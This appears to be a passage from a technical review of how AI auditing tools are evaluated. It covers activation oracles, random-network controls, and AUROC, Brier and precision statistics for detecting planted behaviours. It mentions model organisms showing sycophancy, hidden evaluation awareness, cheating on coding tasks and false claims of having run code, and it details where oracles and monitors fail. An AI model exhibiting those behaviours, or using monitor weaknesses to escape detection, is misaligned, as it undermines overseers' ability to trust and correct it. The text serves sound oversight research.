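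Across five tasks, random groupings had average silhouette scores between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot system's between −0.09 and 0.02. In four of the tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones (rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74). In the fifth, the Pythia task, the correlation was close to zero (0.03).

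Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept that doesn't address every pitfall they found. It scores only the grouping, so a system that sorts the heads perfectly isn't penalised for describing every group wrongly. A system that remembers a grouping scores as well as one that discovers it. So far the method covers only attention heads, and heads that do the same job at different depths may not be interchangeable, because they receive different inputs. The evidence for the method is partly circular, since the rank correlations compare it with the published answers it is meant to replace.

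### Answers that don't need the tool

An auditor can be right without having learned anything from the target model's internals. Activation oracles are especially prone to this because much of their training encourages text inversion (answering from reconstructed text). According to Jakkli and colleagues, about 600,000 of the oracles' roughly one million training examples require them to produce the words before or after a given position. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is "uncertain about modular arithmetic", anyone with the transcript could have said the same. The oracle is also a language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge without using the activations.

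*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities on earlier methods that use one language model to describe another's activations. The best of these, LIT, is a forerunner of activation oracles. A common test consists of questions about facts related to a text, such as the currency of a country it mentions. LIT answered 64 per cent correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model, given the text and no activations, also scored 64 per cent.

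Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. This two-step method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact. Much of LIT's success could therefore come from reconstructing the text, although the experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

To find out whether the answers reflected the target model's knowledge or the describing model's, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people. LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time when each person's attributes matched what their name suggested, but only 3 per cent of the time when the attributes were shuffled. In a reverse experiment, the researchers taught invented facts to the describing model but not to the target. A faithful reading of the target's activations would have scored zero, but LIT scored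 between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so luck could explain the lowest of these scores but not the highest.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) anticipated part of the problem in *Activation Oracles* by using tasks that require information absent from the input text, such as a secret word that a model organism has learned not to say. An oracle can't get that word by reconstructing the text. But Jakkli and colleagues object that these tests relied largely on specially trained model organisms, which may be unusually easy to read. When they steered an ordinary model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned "the mysteries of the sea" while another language model still judged the model's text normal. If training a model organism shifts its activations in a similarly constant way, oracles will do better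 on model organisms than on ordinary models.

Jakkli and colleagues therefore tested the public oracles on ordinary Qwen 3 models, mostly the 32-billion-parameter version:

| Question for the oracle | Cases | Oracle's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What number is the model about to give? | Arithmetic problems (four shown) | Mostly "10" or "12", whatever the problem | None |
| Did the user's preference sway the answer? | 20 prompts | AUROC 0.60 | Probe: 0.77, on its training data |
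| What information is the problem missing? | 54 passages from 25 pairs of problems | 0 correct | None |
| Why is the model about to change course? | 2,300 turning points | About 100 correct, specific and not guessable from the preceding text | Language model with only the nearby words: 0 of 181; with the user's prompt as well: 51 correct |
| The same, after an edit to the earlier reasoning | 15 | 8 correct | None |
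| The same, with four answers to choose from | 15 | 66% | Nearby words only: 47% |
| What are the next and previous words? | Not stated | 0.38 and 0.45 (F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1) | Nearby words only: 0.30 and 0.20 |
| Is the model hiding something about a topic censored in China? | 3 topics, 9 attempts | 5 of 9 | Oracle without activations: 7 of 9; text only: 5 of 9 |

Text inversion can't help with the first three tasks, and the oracle did poorly on all of them. The post's summary gives an AUROC of 0.55 for the user's preference and 1 correct answer in 54 for the missing information, which differ slightly from the figures in its main text. Neither difference matters much, since 20 prompts are too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.60 from chance.

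The missing-information task has the most careful design. The researchers gave the model a problem with all the necessary facts or with one withheld. They then copied a passage from its reasoning on the complete problem, word for word, into its reasoning on the incomplete one. Only the context differed, so an oracle that uses more than the passage's words should sometimes answer differently. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. It also answered that something was missing for 59 per cent of the passages from complete problems.

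The 15 edited cases follow the same logic. Jakkli and colleagues started from cases that the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, while keeping the words at the turning point the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 cases, but in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before the turning point. In the multiple-choice test, the difference between 66 and 47 per cent is 10 correct answers against 7 out of 15, which is too small to rule out chance (Fisher's test, p = 0.46, treating the two sets of answers as separate samples).

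Vague answers cause a related problem, because a lenient judge could pass them whether or not the oracle had read anything. "The model is uncertain about its calculations", for example, fits almost any maths problem. A judge classed 49.4 per cent of 77 oracle answers as generic.

In the censorship test, the oracle found more without activations than with them. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations make the oracle worse, but the result means that its 5 successes with activations are no evidence that it read anything from them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the post, recommends that future evaluations routinely include tasks that text inversion can't solve and a run without activations.

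### Is the oracle at fault, or the test?

The comments under the post contain no rebuttal. One reader suggests training an oracle first to predict the target's words and then its activations, and another asks for a link to an experiment. The substantial reply came from Bauer and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda. Nanda also co-wrote the original criticism. They accept that oracles are often vague and invent details, but argue that some of the tests understate what oracles can do. In their view, the oracles' weak result on user preferences is largely due to how the answers were scored.

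They also argue that the oracle needs to see more of the model's activations. The reason for a change of course may be spread over dozens of tokens, but Jakkli and colleagues supplied activations from only a handful. In a similar task on the smaller Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activations of one token and 2.10 with those of 50. The higher score beat that of Qwen3-8B itself, which answered the same question from the full text.

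This is better evidence than a high score alone, because the comparison model had all the text that the oracle could have reconstructed. But only the oracle was specially trained to answer such questions. A fairer comparison would use a model with the same training that receives text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and found similar performance, but they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If it holds up, they write, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, but they would be no better for monitoring a model than a system that reads its text.

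Negative results need a control as well. When the oracle failed to notice missing information, it may have ignored the activations, or the activations at that point may have contained no trace of the problem. A probe that succeeded on new examples would rule out the second explanation, but Jakkli and colleagues report no probe for this task. Bauer and colleagues recommend tasks that are hard to solve from the text but that a good oracle could plausibly solve. They report a significant improvement for their new oracles on AObench's version of the identical-words test.

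### Random networks as a control

A text-only baseline shows whether an auditor needs the activations. A randomly initialised network with the target's architecture shows whether the auditor's finding depends on anything the target learned. In a similar demonstration from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, probes and circuit-finding methods all produced plausible explanations of random networks.

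The paper turns this control into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to B random ones, and count how many random networks score at least as high as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can give a significant result.

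The paper tried this with 100 random networks on three uses of probes. In the first, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from the random versions at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

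The third test concerned a claim that language models learn a map of the world. Probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. They explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location from the initial word representations alone, and about 38 per cent after those representations had passed through randomised layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised ones, so the model had learned something about geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

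The paper calls beating a completely random network a low bar. Stricter controls randomise only one block of the network or use a partly trained version of it. A random network would be useless as a control for an investigator agent that talks to its target, because it writes gibberish and the agent would recognise it at once. A better control is the same model without the planted behaviour. If the agent reports the behaviour in that model too, it is guessing or remembering.

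## What does AUROC measure, and how precisely?

When a test includes models without the planted behaviour, an auditor can miss a behaviour that is there or report one that isn't. If the auditor gives each model a score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, usually shortened to AUC in medical papers) measures how well the scores separate models with the behaviour from those without it. The AUROC is 1 when every model with the behaviour scores above every model without it, and it averages 0.5 when the auditor guesses.

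### From scores to a curve

Take six models. Three have the planted behaviour, and an auditor gives them scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The other three don't have it, and the auditor gives them 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. To turn the scores into yes/no answers, researchers choose a threshold and treat every score at or above it as a yes. The true-positive rate is the share of positives that get a yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that do. Lowering the threshold one score at a time gives:

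| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (vertical) against the false-positive rate (horizontal) and joins the points. Each positive moves the curve up by a third and each negative moves it right by a third. The area underneath therefore consists of three columns, one for each negative, with heights of 1/3, 1 and 1:

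area = ⅓ × (⅓ + 1 + 1) = 7/9 ≈ 0.78

The height of each column is the share of positives that score higher than that column's negative, because those positives already had a yes when the threshold reached it. The area is the average of these heights, so it equals the share of all positive–negative pairs that are in the right order. Here, seven of the nine pairs are in order, and the other two are out of order because the negative at 0.8 outscores the positives at 0.7 and 0.4. As the number of cases grows, this share approaches the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative.

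Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. They pointed out that the area is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon (or Mann–Whitney) statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether one group's values tend to be larger than another's. The proof does not assume any particular distribution of scores.

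### What follows from the definition

**A tied pair counts as half a correctly ordered pair.** If a positive and a negative share a score, the threshold passes both at once, so the curve moves diagonally and leaves half of that pair's rectangle under it. Hanley and McNeil describe a reader who rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. Of the 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, the reader put 2,487 in the right order and tied 310, so the area is (2,487 + 155)/2,958 = 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings has a larger area, 0.911, because straight lines between a few points cut off some of the area under the smooth curve. An auditor that answers on a coarse scale may therefore get a slightly lower AUROC than it would on a fine one.

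**AUROC needs no threshold.** The curve covers every possible threshold, so researchers can compare auditors before deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. Anyone who uses an auditor still has to choose a threshold.

**AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.** Squaring all six scores above, or changing them in any other way that keeps their order, leaves the AUROC at 0.78. AUROC therefore doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. An auditor that gives every positive 0.99 and every negative 0.98 has a perfect AUROC, even though it rates every harmless model as almost certainly harmful.

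**AUROC's expected value doesn't depend on the base rate**, because the true-positive rate uses only positives and the false-positive rate uses only negatives. Adding a hundred more harmless models of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change it on average. This also means an AUROC can't show how many of an auditor's alarms would be false when hidden behaviours are rare, which is one reason to consider other metrics.

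**For yes/no answers it equals balanced accuracy.** Let t be the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. A random pair is in the right order when the positive gets a yes and the negative a no, which has probability t(1 − f). The pair ties when both get the same answer, which has probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). Counting ties as half gives:

AUROC = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = ½[t + (1 − f)]

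When the auditor answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of its accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, so it depends on the auditor's cut-off between yes and no. With the six scores above, a cut-off of 0.5 gives 0.67 and a cut-off of 0.35 gives 0.83, while the full scores give 0.78. An AUROC based on yes/no answers is therefore not directly comparable with one based on graded scores.

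### Values below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that negatives outscore positives more often than the reverse. Flipping the scores turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so an auditor with a true AUROC of 0.2 has useful information but ranks the models backwards. The cause may be a coding error, such as swapped labels, or a real effect. For example, an auditor may treat firm denial of a behaviour as evidence that a model lacks it. If training has taught the model organisms to deny the behaviour more firmly than ordinary models do, the auditor will tend to give the organisms lower scores.

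In a small test, chance is often the most likely explanation for an AUROC below 0.5. With five positives and five negatives, an auditor that scores at random is equally likely to produce any of the 252 possible orderings, and 39 of them (15 per cent) give an AUROC of 0.28 or less. Researchers should decide before the test whether high or low scores count as a yes. If they reverse the scores whenever the AUROC falls below 0.5, a random auditor will average 0.66 in a test of this size.

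### The standard error

The nine pairs in the six-model example aren't nine independent results, because each model appears in three of them. If the auditor happens to score one negative far too high, several pairs go wrong together. With m positives, n negatives and a true AUROC of A, the formula that Hanley and McNeil use allows for this:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

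The first term is the variance of a single pair. The second covers pairs that share a negative, where Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative. The third covers pairs that share a positive, where Q₂ is the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. If the outcomes of pairs that share a case were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would both equal A² and the last two terms would be zero.

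Researchers can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ from their results. For planning a test, Hanley and McNeil assume that the scores follow exponential distributions, which gives:

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

At an AUROC of 0.8, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. With five positives and five negatives:

SE² = [0.16 + 4 × 0.027 + 4 × 0.071] / 25 = 0.022, so SE ≈ 0.15

With 100 of each, the standard error is about 0.03. The same formula gives:

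| Positives + negatives | AUROC 0.6 | AUROC 0.8 | AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 + 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20 + 20 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 + 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5 + 100 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Jakkli and colleagues' activation oracle reached an AUROC of 0.60 on 20 prompts. If half of the prompts were positive, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.85.

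A test with five positives and five negatives has 25 positive-negative pairs, so without ties the AUROC can only change in steps of 0.04. Moving one positive from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers it by 0.20. An auditor that ranks at random would score 0.8 or more in 7.5 per cent of such tests.

### The smaller class sets the limit

The last row of the table has 105 cases, but its standard error is almost as large as that of the first row, which has 10. Adding negatives shows more precisely where each positive ranks among them, but there are still only five positives. However many negatives are added, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.8 stays above √((Q₂ − A²)/5) ≈ 0.12. This matters for auditing because harmless models (the negatives) are much easier to obtain than model organisms (the positives).

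The exact limit depends on how the scores are distributed. The exponential assumption treats the two classes differently, so with 100 positives and 5 negatives the standard error is 0.08 instead of 0.12. If both classes had normal distributions with equal spread, it would be about 0.10 whichever class had 5 examples.

After comparing several distributions, Hanley and McNeil concluded that such differences are minor and that the AUROC alone almost fully determines its standard error. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, disagrees, warning that sample-size calculations are very sensitive to assumptions about the variance. Blume's warning seems safer for auditors to follow. Suppose an auditor scores 80 per cent of planted behaviours above every harmless model and the rest below every harmless model. Each positive then ranks above either all the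 negatives or none, so the AUROC is the share of behaviours the auditor found, 0.8. With five positives the standard error is √(0.16/5) ≈ 0.18, and adding negatives doesn't reduce it.

### The DeLong interval

The usual interval for an AUROC, named after DeLong, estimates the variance from the results themselves. For each positive, it takes the share of negatives that score lower. For each negative, it takes the share of positives that score higher. In the six-model example, the positives' shares are 1, 2/3 and 2/3, and the negatives' shares are 1/3, 1 and 1. Both sets average 7/9, the AUROC. The squared standard error is the sample variance of each set divided by the number of cases in it, added together:

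SE² = 0.037/3 + 0.148/3 = 0.062, so SE ≈ 0.25

The normal 95% interval here runs from 0.29 to an impossible 1.26.

pROC, a widely used statistics package, describes the method as "asymptotically exact", meaning that it becomes correct as the sample grows. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, measured how it does before then by simulating 10,000 tests for each combination of sample size and true AUROC. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, the 95% interval contained the true value 90 per cent of the time when that value was 0.76, and only 79 per cent of the time when it was 0.92. With 100 of each, coverage was about 94 per cent in both cases.

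Much of the trouble near 1 comes from symmetry. The AUROC can't exceed 1, so estimates of a high true value spread further downwards than upwards. A common remedy is to calculate the interval on the logit scale, ln(A/(1 − A)), which has no upper or lower limit, and then convert the ends back:

logit(A) ± 1.96 × SE / [A(1 − A)]

For an AUROC of 0.8 with five of each class, the plain interval is 0.51 to 1.09 and the logit interval is 0.39 to 0.96. Only the plain interval excludes 0.5, so whether researchers report that the auditor beat chance could depend on which interval they use. With 100 of each class, the two intervals are nearly identical.

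Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, found that the logit interval had coverage between 95 and 96 per cent with 40 cases, while the plain interval's coverage fell to 89 per cent at a true AUROC of 0.9. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) also reports accurate logit intervals with as few as 63 cases. However, the transformation doesn't correct a poor variance estimate. Kampf and colleagues devised new intervals for tests in which the number of positives is random. With 20 cases, the logit version of these intervals contained a true AUROC of 0.76 only 60 per cent of the time and never contained a true AUROC of 0.92.

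Many papers report an AUROC and the number of cases but no interval. For these, Kottas and colleagues offer a rough formula that needs nothing else, where n is now the total number of cases:

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/(0.75n − 1))

At an AUROC of 0.8, this method gives standard errors of 0.16 for 10 cases and 0.03 for 200, close to Hanley and McNeil's. It assumes classes of equal size, and its typical coverage dropped to 76 per cent when one class had nine times as many cases as the other.

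### The bootstrap interval

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the AUROC without a variance formula. Software draws at random from the observed positives, with replacement, until it has as many as before, and does the same for the negatives. It then calculates the AUROC of the new set. It repeats this many times (2,000 by default in pROC) and takes the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

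With very few cases, the resamples only reuse the same handful of scores. The interval fails worst when every positive outscores every negative. Every resample is then perfectly separated too, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1. DeLong's interval also shrinks to 1, because all the shares it uses equal 1. The manual page *Compute the confidence interval of a ROC curve* calls this output misleading, and the software prints a warning. The logit interval can't be calculated in this case.

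Perfect separation is not rare in small tests. Under Hanley and McNeil's exponential assumption, an auditor with a true AUROC of 0.8 would perfectly separate five positives from five negatives about 12 per cent of the time. A cautious way to get an interval after perfect separation is to match each positive with a different negative at random. This gives five independent pairs, all in the right order, and a Clopper–Pearson interval for the AUROC of 0.48 to 1. The interval is wider than necessary because it ignores the other 20 pairs, but ten cases are too few to estimate AUROC precisely.

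Both methods also fail when they treat related results as independent. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* simulated repeated tests on the same animals. When results from the same animal were strongly related, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true AUROC only 63 to 82 per cent of the time. Repeated runs on the same target model could cause the same problem.

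If the auditor is a trained classifier, such as a probe, these intervals apply only to that particular probe and don't account for chance variation in training. Kampf and colleagues trained classifiers with 100 input features on 800 examples and tested them on 200 more. DeLong's interval contained the trained classifier's own AUROC 95 per cent of the time, but that of an ideally trained classifier only 68 per cent of the time. A probe with a low AUROC may therefore have had too little training data, even if its interval is narrow.

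### Pooling cases from several behaviours

Researchers with few cases per behaviour may combine them all into one AUROC. The result can be far from the AUROC within any of the behaviours. Imagine an auditor that gives every model 0.8 when the question is about flattery and 0.3 when it is about sabotage, whatever the model does. Within each behaviour all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose that the test has 8 positives and 2 negatives for flattery, and 2 positives and 8 negatives for sabotage:

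| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Flattery | 16 | 8 (all tied) |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | 16 | 8 (all tied) |
| Flattery | Sabotage | 64 | 64 |
| Sabotage | Flattery | 4 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 80/100 = 0.80, although the auditor can't tell a model that has the behavior from one that doesn't. It has only learned that most of the flattery cases were positive.

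Pooling can also make a good auditor look worse. If flattery positives score 0.9 and negatives 0.8, while sabotage positives score 0.3 and negatives 0.2, the AUROC within each behaviour is 1. But with equal numbers in all four groups, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because every sabotage positive scores below every flattery negative.

The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs obtained by comparing each group's positives with each group's negatives, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows for two groups of patients. The weight on positives from group a and negatives from group b is a's share of all positives multiplied by b's share of all negatives. With ten behaviours of equal size, only a tenth of the pairs compare models within the same behaviour. The other nine tenths depend partly on whether the auditor's scores are generally higher for some behaviours than for others.

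The same problem occurs in other fields. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) constructs a map with a pooled AUROC of 0.73 but AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated two sets of scans, with the scores in one set shifted upwards. Combining the sets inflated the AUROC when the shifted set had more positives and deflated it when that set had fewer. The paper recommends evaluating each set separately or, if the shift is small, giving the sets the same base rate. Equal base rates aren't enough when the shift is large, as the fall from 1 to 0.75 above shows.

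An auditor's simplest solution is to calculate the AUROC within each behaviour and average the results. This reduces precision only slightly. If all cases are independent and the true AUROC is 0.8, the average over ten behaviours with five positives and five negatives each has a standard error of 0.047, compared with 0.045 for a pooled set of 50 positives and 50 negatives. The pooled AUROC is still useful to someone who plans to apply one threshold to every behaviour, because shifts in scores between behaviours would then cause mistakes.

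### Leaving out borderline cases

Researchers sometimes drop cases whose correct label is unclear, such as a model that shows the planted behaviour only faintly. These are often the hardest cases for an auditor, so removing them tends to raise the AUROC. If researchers excluded the harmless model that scored 0.8 in the six-model example because it showed a trace of the behaviour, all six remaining pairs would be in the correct order and the AUROC would rise from 0.78 to 1.

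The effect is just as strong in a large test. Suppose that half of the positives and half of the negatives are borderline. The auditor orders 95 per cent of pairs correctly when both cases are clear, 75 per cent when one is borderline and 55 per cent when both are. Its AUROC on all the cases is:

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.75

On the clear cases alone, the AUROC is 0.95. Conversely, *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* gives an example where excluding easy cases lowers the AUROC. Distance from the nearest geological fault was used to predict where points lie on a map. The AUROC was 0.89 for the whole area but fell to 0.79 when the analysis excluded the easy locations more than 20 km from a fault.

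Excluding unclear cases can be reasonable, because a wrong label would penalise a correct auditor. But the resulting AUROC applies only to clear cases, so it would be unfair to compare it with the AUROC of an auditor tested on a full range of cases. Tests that ask auditors to distinguish strongly trained model organisms from untouched models have the same limitation, because they contain almost no borderline cases. An auditor's AUROC will probably be lower on models that have picked up a behaviour weakly or by accident.

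## Which metric suits which kind of output?

When an auditor answers a yes/no question, researchers can score either the answer or how strongly the auditor leaned towards it, and the two can give very different results. Bauer and colleagues asked the original activation oracle whether a model had changed its answer to please the user (sycophancy). The oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUROC, which takes the strength of its leaning into account, was 0.83.

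### An oracle that keeps answering "No"

Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question, and on a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, "No" is right half the time. The useful information was in how narrowly "No" won. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible word a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. Researchers can therefore score the oracle by its margin:

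m = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

If the oracle always picks the more likely word, it says "Yes" only when the margin m is above zero. Suppose the margins are −1 and −2 for two sycophantic answers and −3 and −4 for two honest ones. The oracle says "No" to all four, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. But both sycophantic answers have higher margins than both honest ones, so the AUROC is 1.

An AUROC of 0.83 is less impressive than it may seem, because the best possible threshold would give an accuracy of only about 75 per cent if the margins of both classes followed normal distributions with equal spread.

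The 0.83 is the better measure of what the oracle had detected, while the 0.50 better reflects that a user would have learned nothing from reading its answers. To use the margins, the user would need a threshold, and setting one requires similar cases with known answers. Researchers can produce hundreds of examples of sycophancy, but they have none of a hidden behaviour that nobody has found yet. Bauer and colleagues report that rephrasing the question changed accuracy much more than AUROC. This makes sense if a new phrasing moves all the margins up or down together, but it also means that a threshold tuned for one phrasing may fail for another.

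Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC as the default for yes/no questions. That is good advice for testing whether an oracle has access to some information. Anyone who offers the oracle as a tool should also report its accuracy at a threshold they set using other cases.

They also argue that the "No" habit largely explains the near-chance result on sycophancy that Jakkli and colleagues reported. But that result was an AUROC of 0.60, and a constant lean towards "No" can't lower an AUROC calculated from margins. Unless Jakkli and colleagues calculated theirs from the yes/no answers, the small sample is a simpler explanation, since the wide interval around 0.60 includes 0.83.

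### Asking in both orders

A model may also favour whichever option the question names first. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, dealt with this by asking each question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and averaging the two margins. They had trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and they wanted to know whether an oracle could predict the § from earlier activations. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". If the evidence contributes s and the preference for the first option contributes b, the margins in favour of "evaluation" are s + b and s − b, which average to s.

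A preference that is equally strong in every case wouldn't affect the AUROC computed within one order. Averaging helps when the preference varies between cases, or when someone reads the sign of the margin as the answer.

Every extra way of scoring gives researchers another chance to pick a flattering one. Donnelly and colleagues had 18 ways, each combining a layer, a wording and an answer order. The best had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. The same model without the oracle training scored 0.362 by that method, but 0.580 by the best of its own 18. Using the oracle's best method for both models therefore made the training seem much more helpful than comparing each model at its best. Donnelly and colleagues concluded that the oracle adds at most a little information.

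### Are the probabilities right?

AUROC ignores calibration. An auditor is well calibrated if, among the models to which it gives an 80 per cent chance of having a behaviour, about 80 per cent do have it. The Brier score is a common measure that takes calibration into account. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, then:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

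A perfect Brier score is 0, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The earlier auditor with a perfect AUROC, which gave every positive 0.99 and every negative 0.98, scores 0.48 on a balanced test, much worse than answering 0.5 every time.

The Brier score rewards auditors for stating their real beliefs. If the true chance of a behaviour is q, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

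This is smallest when p = q, so an auditor can't gain by exaggerating its confidence. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) bases a training reward on the same formula. The paper trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, the "observer". For some questions, the observer predicts how often the model will show a behaviour after an edit to the prompt. Its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is roughly the share of ten sampled answers that showed the behaviour.

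Brier scores are hard to interpret when positives are rare. If 1 model in 200 has a behaviour, an auditor that always gives a probability of 0 scores 0.005, which looks excellent. Researchers should therefore compare an auditor's score with that of a constant forecast equal to the base rate.

Stated probabilities can also lower an auditor's AUROC, because models tend to give round numbers, which creates ties. The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907 when the researchers read the probabilities directly from its answer words, and 0.823 when it reasoned first and then stated a percentage. The researchers suspect that the answer format explains most of the gap, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of reasoning.

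### When most models are harmless

Suppose an auditor detects 90 per cent of models with a hidden behaviour and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. If 1 model in 200 has the behaviour, then 10 of 2,000 models have it, and the auditor flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 1,990 models without it. Only 9 of roughly 109 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are correct.

The share of alarms that are correct is the auditor's precision. With a base rate π, a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f, it is:

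precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

On a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same auditor would have a precision of 95 per cent. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings.

Precision can be much higher on a balanced test set than on the data it was drawn from. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* includes a test that puts a statement of harmful intent before a biology or chemistry question and counts the response as a lie if the model changes its usual answer. This produced 73 lies and 3,983 honest answers. The test set kept all the lies and 73 of the honest answers, which is a sensible way to estimate an AUROC. But an auditor that detects 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers would have a precision of 95 per cent on those 146 items and only 25 per cent on the full set.

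An auditor with low precision can still be useful. In the example with 2,000 models, the auditor reduces the number that need a closer look to about 109 and misses only one of the ten bad ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how much effort the closer look takes and what happens to a model after a false alarm.

### Precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against the detection rate (recall) as the threshold falls. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUPRC). A simple way to calculate it is to average, over all positives, the precision at the threshold where each one is first classified as positive.

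In the earlier six-model example, the positives scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the negatives scored 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. When the threshold reaches the first positive, the only alarm is correct. At the second, 2 of 3 alarms are correct, and at the third, 3 of 4. The AUPRC is therefore:

⅓ × (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) = 0.81

Replacing each negative with ten identical ones leaves the AUROC at 0.78. But ten false alarms now come before the second positive, so the precisions at the three positives are 1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the AUPRC falls to 0.47.

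An auditor that guesses at random has an AUPRC close to the base rate, while its AUROC averages 0.5. An AUPRC of 0.47 is therefore poor if half the cases are positive and good if 1 in 11 is. For the same reason, an AUPRC from a balanced test would greatly overstate how well an auditor would do on mostly harmless models. Researchers can correct for this by recalculating precision at each threshold with the base rate they expect.

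### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Researchers can also set an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, such as 1 per cent of harmless models, and report the detection rate at that threshold. Auditors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates. The earlier auditor that scored 80 per cent of planted behaviours above every harmless model and the rest below them all has an AUROC of 0.8, and it detects that 80 per cent with no false alarms. An auditor with the same AUROC whose scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread detects only 13 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

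This measure needs many harmless models, even though extra negatives do little to make an AUROC more precise when positives are few. With 20 harmless models, one false alarm gives a rate of 5 per cent, and even zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300.

### Averages that conceal opposite changes

Researchers often summarise an auditor's performance on several tasks by averaging the AUROCs. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained two activation oracles by the same recipe, one on an existing mix of data and one on the data it had made for its observer:

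| Task for the oracle | Existing data | Observer's data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model bend its judgement to suit the user? | 0.829 | 0.763 | −0.066 |
| Did it change its answer because of a harmful context? | 0.914 | 0.903 | −0.011 |
| Is it cheating on a coding task? | 0.808 | 0.950 | +0.142 |
| Did it falsely claim to be human or to have run code? | 0.856 | 0.712 | −0.144 |
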